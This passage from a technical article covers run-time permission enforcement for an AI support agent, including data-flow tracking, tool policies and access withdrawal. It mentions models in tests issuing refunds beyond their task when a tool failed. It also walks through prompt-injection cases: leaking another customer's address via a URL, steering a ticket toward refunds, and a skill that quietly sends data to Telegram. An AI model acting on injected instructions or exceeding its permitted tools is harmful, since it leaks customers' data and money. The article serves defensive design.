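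The results support removing the wider tool wherever a narrower one can do the job. When the agent does need the wider tool, training and instructions can reduce misuse, but even the best results leave some risk, and the tests didn't include anyone trying to cause misuse. Parkinson and colleagues describe privilege labels as a complement to enforcement, and Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that limits have to be enforced outside the model. At the shop, the agent never needs issue_refund to check a payment. For tickets that do justify a refund, the tool needs a technical limit on what the agent can pay out, even if testing finds no misuse.

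## Enforcing limits at run time and withdrawing unused access

When the shop's reviewer made her month 8 decisions, she assumed that lookup_customer returns only the record of the ticket's author, that carrier_status contacts only the delivery companies, and that the agent has no other way to send data to a website. If a programmer later adds another site to carrier_status for a quick test, her approval stays on file, but the reasoning behind it no longer holds. Her review protects the shop only as long as software outside the model refuses any call that violates those assumptions.

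### Why checking each call is not enough

The simplest way to enforce limits is to check each call separately to see whether the account may use that tool with those inputs. In month 5, such a check would have allowed the shop's agent to call lookup_customer and then fetch_url, even if the URL contained the record the agent had just looked up.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering" and gives an example that involves no attacker. An agent preparing a summary for executives reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both, and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, but together the steps send salary data outside the company.

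Such flaws are common in software that has been checked for them. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. To prevent multi-tool vulnerabilities, the software has to keep dangerous tools apart or track the data the agent has already accessed.

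### Offering only the tools the task needs

Microsoft recommends designing roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams. The agent keeps a minimal role, gets extra privileges only for a workflow that requires them, and loses them automatically when the workflow ends. The shop can limit tools in the same way by having the client offer a different set for each category of ticket.

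| Ticket category | Tools offered besides read_ticket and reply_to_ticket |
|---|---|
| Product question | search_help_pages |
| Delivery | carrier_status |
| Account details | lookup_customer |
| Payment | payment_status |
| Refund | payment_status and a refund tool |

If payment_status returns an error on a payment ticket, the agent can't issue a refund instead, as models often did in tests when they had a wider set of tools. The client also has to reject calls to tools it didn't offer, because a model may call a tool whose name it has seen elsewhere.

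The ticket's text must not affect which category is chosen. If the model chooses the category after reading the ticket, an injected instruction can lead it to choose "refund". If customers choose from a menu, the text can't affect the choice, but an attacker can still pick "refund". If 5% of tickets are refund requests, the other 95% can't lead to a payment, but the shop still needs a limit for the 5%.

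The shop can put that limit in its own refund tool. The agent supplies an order number and an amount, and the shop's server checks that the order belongs to the ticket's author and that the refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid. The server returns the money only to the original card, sends any refund over £30 to staff, and stops issuing refunds at £500 a day. An attacker may still get the agent to refund a purchase that doesn't qualify, but the shop can't lose more than £500 a day this way. The server holds the payment key, and the provider's issue_refund stays on hold, since the agent could use it to bypass these checks.

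### Intersecting the agent's permissions with the user's

When an agent works for several people, the software can limit each call to the permissions that the agent and the current user both have. For example, a personnel agent can read everyone's leave and salary, while a manager may read only her own team's leave. When she asks the agent a question, it can read only her team's leave. If the agent passes the request to another agent, the software also removes any permissions the second agent lacks, so access can't grow along the way.

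At the shop, the user is the person who wrote the ticket. Customers may see only their own records, and the reviewer added that limit to lookup_customer in month 8.

The outside systems must apply the intersection themselves on every call. Microsoft warns that the weakest point is any integration that relies on an earlier program to have done the check.

Limiting an agent to actions that both it and its user are permitted to take prevents a clerk from using the agent to read the finance director's salary. It doesn't prevent the agent from leaking data that its user is allowed to see. In the 2025 GitHub demonstration, the user had access to the private repositories and permission to publish on the public one, so this limit would have allowed the agent to do both.

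### Tracking where data may go

ChainCaps closes this gap by attaching a list of permitted destinations to the data. It is a proxy, a program between the agent and its MCP servers that every call and result passes through.

A destination consists of an operation and a scope, such as "reply, to Ana" or "web request, to one delivery company's site". The budget of a piece of data, written B, is the set of destinations it may still reach. If a budget contains a destination, it also contains every narrower one, so permission to send data to a whole site includes permission to send it to one page there. People write each source's starting budget in a file called a manifest. For each tool t, the manifest also sets an upper limit, Pass(t), on the budget of anything the tool produces.

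When a tool produces y from the inputs x₁ to xₖ, the proxy computes

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

The output may therefore go only to destinations allowed for every input. Before a tool sends anything, the proxy works out the destination from the call and checks that it is in the budget of every input to the message.

The proxy can't determine which parts of the model's context led to a particular output, so it treats every output as dependent on the whole context up to that point. It keeps one budget for that context and intersects it with the budget of each new result.

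Suppose the month 5 agent runs behind this proxy. In a ticket, Ana tells the agent to look up another customer, Ben, put his home address in a URL on her website, and fetch that URL. The context starts with no restrictions.

| Step | Budget of the new data | Budget of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket returns Ana's ticket | Reply to Ana, show to staff, request to the delivery company | Reply to Ana, show to staff, request to the delivery company |
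| lookup_customer returns Ben's record | Reply to Ben, show to staff | Show to staff |
| The model writes a URL containing Ben's address | Show to staff | Show to staff |
| The agent calls fetch_url with that URL | The call needs "request to Ana's website" | The proxy blocks the call |

The ticket and Ben's record have only one destination in common, "show to staff." Translating or encoding Ben's address first wouldn't help Ana, because the new version would inherit the same budget. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in general, a call gets through only if every source behind it allowed that destination from the start, because an intersection can only remove destinations. The exception is a signed token that releases one particular message once. The shop could let its staff issue these tokens.

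The same trace shows that the method can also block harmless replies. Once the agent has read Ben's record, it can't reply to Ana at all, even to say that it can't help her, so staff have to take over the ticket. In a legitimate ticket, the agent can check the delivery company's site before it looks up Ana's record but not afterwards, because her record isn't allowed to be sent to the delivery company. The proxy can reset the context's budget between tickets, but this is safe only if the client also clears what the model has read.

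### Combining the tools' policies

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft label each whole tool with a policy. The policy specifies the highest sensitivity of data the tool handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether it can send data outside the organisation, which networks it may run in, and how long a session with it may last. Before a session starts, a program combines the policies of all the requested tools, taking the highest sensitivity, the networks allowed for every tool, and the shortest time limit.

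The program blocks the session if the combined sensitivity is Confidential or higher and any tool sends data outside. In the default "clearance" mode, it also blocks any tool whose level is lower than the session's. The alternative "taint" mode omits this check, so an Internal planning tool can process Confidential data as long as the data stays inside.

The program has to check all the tools together because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in the office or cloud network, another in the cloud or warehouse network, and a third in the office or warehouse network. Each pair has a network in common, but all three tools have none in common.

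A tool's policy doesn't show which file the agent will open, so a further check looks up the label of each file or record as the agent opens it. The session's sensitivity can rise but never fall. In one demonstration, an agent reads public documents, queries employees' salaries, and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The program blocks the upload and ends the session.

This scheme is coarser than ChainCaps. If the shop labels customer records Confidential and counts a reply to a customer as sending data outside, the program blocks the combination of lookup_customer and reply_to_ticket in both modes. It cannot express a rule that Ana's record may go to Ana but not to Ben.

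### Rules about paths

Under mandatory access control, central rules determine what each program may do, regardless of its own settings. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents with a system called SEAgent. An administrator labels each tool by what it acts on, the type of operation (read, write or execute), how sensitive the operation is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they contain personal data. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others.

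Each rule describes a path through this graph. One rule denies any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. At the shop, the path from read_ticket through the agent to issue_refund would match, so SEAgent would block the refund. A rule can also make SEAgent prompt the user, who may answer "Always allow this pattern". That answer creates an exception with no expiry date, but it needs one like any other permission.

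SEAgent allows an action if no rule matches it, whereas ChainCaps blocks a tool that appears to send data to a destination its manifests don't cover. If the team forgets to label a new tool, SEAgent may let a dangerous call through, while ChainCaps is more likely to block a harmless one.

SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each request. Otherwise, an earlier web search could make an unrelated request look like an attack. When a request depends on an earlier one, a memory module retrieves the relevant entries and restores their links in the graph.

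### Guards inside skills

Whether an action is excessive can depend on the request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a published skill that records periods of concentrated work and charts them. Asking for last week's chart also triggers instructions to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram. Sending it would be appropriate if the user had asked to share the report.

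SkillScope generates requests that lead to a suspicious action and runs the skill on each request twice, once as published and once without the action. A language model compares the runs. The action is over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a request calls for it. Some of these restrictions are written into the skill's instructions, so unlike a proxy, they work only if the model follows them.

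### Results of the tests

| System | Test set | Attacks or violations stopped | Effect on ordinary work | Added cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainCaps | 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, with five models and three runs each | Attack success fell from 25–68% to 0–4.8% | The agents completed 96–100% of ordinary tasks, down from 100% | 0.13 milliseconds per call (median) | Manifests are correct, and the proxy sees the data move |
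| Compositional policies | 32 tools under 16 policies, plus three demonstrations | Refused 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of triples (42.5% and 60.5% in taint mode) | No measurement | No measurement | Every tool and resource has a correct label |
| SEAgent | InjecAgent and AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for ordinary tasks | No attack succeeded in either set; 39% did on AgentDojo without a defence | Two false alarms; with memory on, correctness was 68.3% instead of 73.0% | 3–6 milliseconds per rule check, plus the memory module | Tools are trustworthy, and their fixed labels are correct |
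| SkillScope | 200 skills, half of them over-privileged | Over-privileged actions fell from 472 to 54 | The agent completed all 249 legitimate tasks | About 46,700 tokens per skill | The excess shows up in the skill's files or test runs |

ChainCaps' performance depends most on how well its manifests are written. In a separate test, it blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, 90.9% with manifests written using a checklist, and 27.3% with naive ones. With the naive manifests, the agents also completed only half of the ordinary tasks. On a set of harder ordinary tasks, the proxy wrongly intervened in 45% of cases, or 20% when it reset the budget between tasks. The 96–100% in the table is therefore probably too favourable for complicated work. The attacks that still succeeded mostly involved shell commands, scripts that the agent wrote and ran later, or injected instructions.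 Jiang and colleagues chose the 82 tasks to concentrate on combinations, so the success rates without ChainCaps don't describe everyday use.

The percentages for compositional policies aren't comparable with the others because they count refused combinations, not attacks. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages also depend on how the catalogue spreads its policies over the four levels. In that catalogue, the email policy can't combine with any other, so no agent could read a document and then email someone about it. Schneider and colleagues argue that a company can correct a wrong refusal but can't take back a leak. That is a good reason to refuse by default when payroll data is involved, but without a measurement of lost tasks, nobody can tell how much useful work the refusals prevent.

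SEAgent's results against attacks are strong, though Ji and colleagues wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind. Both false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would let an injected instruction in an article reach the same tools. Correctness fell on average with memory on, but the change varied widely between tasks. It fell from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks with two tools, but rose by about 2 percentage points on tasks with one tool and by about 11 on those with three or more.

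SkillScope's 89% reduction covers only the over-privileged actions it detected, counted once for each request that triggered them. It missed another 35. If the guards have no effect on those, 89 of the 507 actions would remain, a reduction of about 82%. The guards performed similarly in four commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, where they eliminated 86% to 90% of the detected actions.

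When an agent has only a few tools, like the shop's, narrowing each tool and keeping a separate list for each kind of ticket removes most of the danger, and staff can check both without special software. Data tracking is more useful for an agent that has to keep a browser or a general email tool, provided someone can maintain accurate manifests.

### Asking a person or predicting the answer

Some decisions still need a person, such as whether to release a blocked message or pay a large refund. But people approve frequent approval requests by habit, and they often misjudge what an agent needs.

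Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. The participants decided which data it could share with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need, and participants were warned that the assistant might ask for too much.

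Nine in ten participants shared unneeded data in at least 15% of the requests they saw. They shared it about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive data, sometimes too careful, and withheld social security numbers in 46% of cases where the task required them. The assistant was imaginary, so people might behave differently when their own data is at stake.

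The researchers then built a model to predict each person's answers, so that an agent wouldn't have to ask. It combines the person's earlier decisions with those of people who answered similarly. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions to learn from and 85.1% with the full history.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes the model makes. People had allowed 5,244 (69.3%) of the 7,563 decisions in the test data. The model wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people refused and wrongly denied 14.8% of those they allowed. Over 1,000 decisions with the same mix, these error rates give the following result.

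| | The model allows | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The person would allow (693) | 590 | 103 |
| The person would refuse (307) | 47 | 260 |

The model makes about 150 mistakes. In 103 of them, the agent lacks data its user would have shared, a nuisance the user will probably notice. In the other 47, the agent shares data against the user's wishes, and the user may never find out.

An attacker would change the mix of requests. If all 1,000 came from a malicious tool and the user would have refused every one, 152 would get through at the same error rate. If the errors were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

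The model can also decide only when it is confident and leave the rest to the user. With a strict threshold, it decided 25.9% of requests and was right on 94.4% of those. Of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259 and get about 15 wrong, and the user would still face 741 prompts.

These results look better than they would be in use, for two reasons. First, the researchers tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which are probably harder to predict. Second, a prediction counted as correct if it matched the person's answer, so even a perfect model would share as much unneeded data as its user. Predicted approval is reasonable for film preferences or meeting times, but a fixed limit is safer for customer records and payments.

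### Withdrawing access

Enforcement keeps an agent within its permissions, but permissions accumulate unless someone removes them. The shop can withdraw unused access in six steps.

1. **Give every permission an owner and an expiry date.** The credential or setting stops working on that date unless the owner renews it and names the task that still needs it.
2. **Compare granted with used permissions.** The reviewer takes the granted permissions from the systems that issue the keys and the used ones from those systems' logs. The payment key, for example, has permission to read payments and to issue refunds, but the log shows only reads.
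3. **Rehearse the removal in a copy.** She reruns past tickets without the permission and looks for tasks that fail.
4. **Switch it off on trial.** The team disables the permission for a set period without deleting it, and records every call that fails as a result.
5. **Provide a way back.** If a rare task needs the permission, the owner can restore it for a day or two, after which it expires again.
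6. **Delete it and check.** The team removes the permission from the key as well as the tool from the list, cancels any tokens still in use, and makes a harmless call that should now fail.

The rehearsal matters because a permission that looks excessive may be needed for some legitimate tasks. When Wu, Wang and colleagues deleted the over-privileged actions from their skills, the agent could complete only 144 of the 249 legitimate tasks.

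Many companies would rather automate the decision with a rule that removes anything unused for 90 days. Suppose the shop adds annual_statement, a tool that lists a business customer's purchases for the year, and the agent uses it only on 15 January. The rule removes the tool on 15 April, so the agent doesn't have it when a customer asks for a statement the following 15 January.

Tools that people need at irregular times have a similar problem. If people need a tool at random times, r times a year on average, the chance that they don't need it in a 90-day period is e^(−90r/365). That is 78% for a tool needed once a year, 37% for one needed four times a year, and 5% for one needed monthly. Most 90-day checks would classify the yearly tool as unused.

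A 13-month window would keep annual_statement, but it would also keep every forgotten test credential for 13 months. It is better to remove the tool after 90 days and restore it on request. If each restoration lasts two days, the agent has the tool for two days a year instead of 365, and one customer waits a few hours for a statement. A delay in restoring an emergency tool could cause harm, so the owner should record an exemption with a reason, and the team should test the tool regularly.

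An unused-access rule also won't remove a permission the agent uses often, however dangerous it is. By month 8, the agent hadn't used fetch_url since month 6, so a 90-day rule wouldn't yet have removed it. The rule would never have removed the original lookup_customer, which the agent used every day and which contributed to two of the three forbidden outcomes. Microsoft therefore recommends analysing permissions in aggregate as well as removing stale ones.

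It also advises teams to practise withdrawing an agent's access the way they test other features, by disabling its identity, replacing its credentials and reversing its changes. A drill at the shop might show that switching off the support agent takes two minutes, but a copy of its database key in the newsletter program still works.

### Measures to follow over time

If the shop had tracked three numbers every month, it would have seen its agent growing long before anyone studied the agent's tools in detail. These are the number of forbidden outcomes in the agent's closure, the share of its credentials' permissions that went unused in the past 90 days, and the number of days since someone last reviewed the whole agent.

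| Measure | Month 5 | Month 8, before the changes | Month 8, after the changes | Month 10, when the update arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outcomes within reach | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0, with issue_refund on hold |
| Permissions unused | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Days since the last full review | No full review yet | No full review yet | 0 | About 60 |

The unused permission is the payment key's right to issue refunds, which the month 8 changes left in place. If the team moves that key to the shop's refund server, the agent's share falls to 0 of 3, and the server needs its own entry.

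Each of these numbers can improve without the agent's access becoming any safer. The count of forbidden outcomes falls if someone deletes a rule, so the reviewer should keep the rules under version control and recalculate the counts for earlier months whenever the rules change. The unused share falls if the agent starts using a permission it doesn't need, and a hurried review resets the third number just as a careful one does. In a company with many agents, averages can also hide the worst case. A list of every agent that can reach a forbidden outcome, with its owner's name and how many days it has been able to do so, is harder to ignore than an average.
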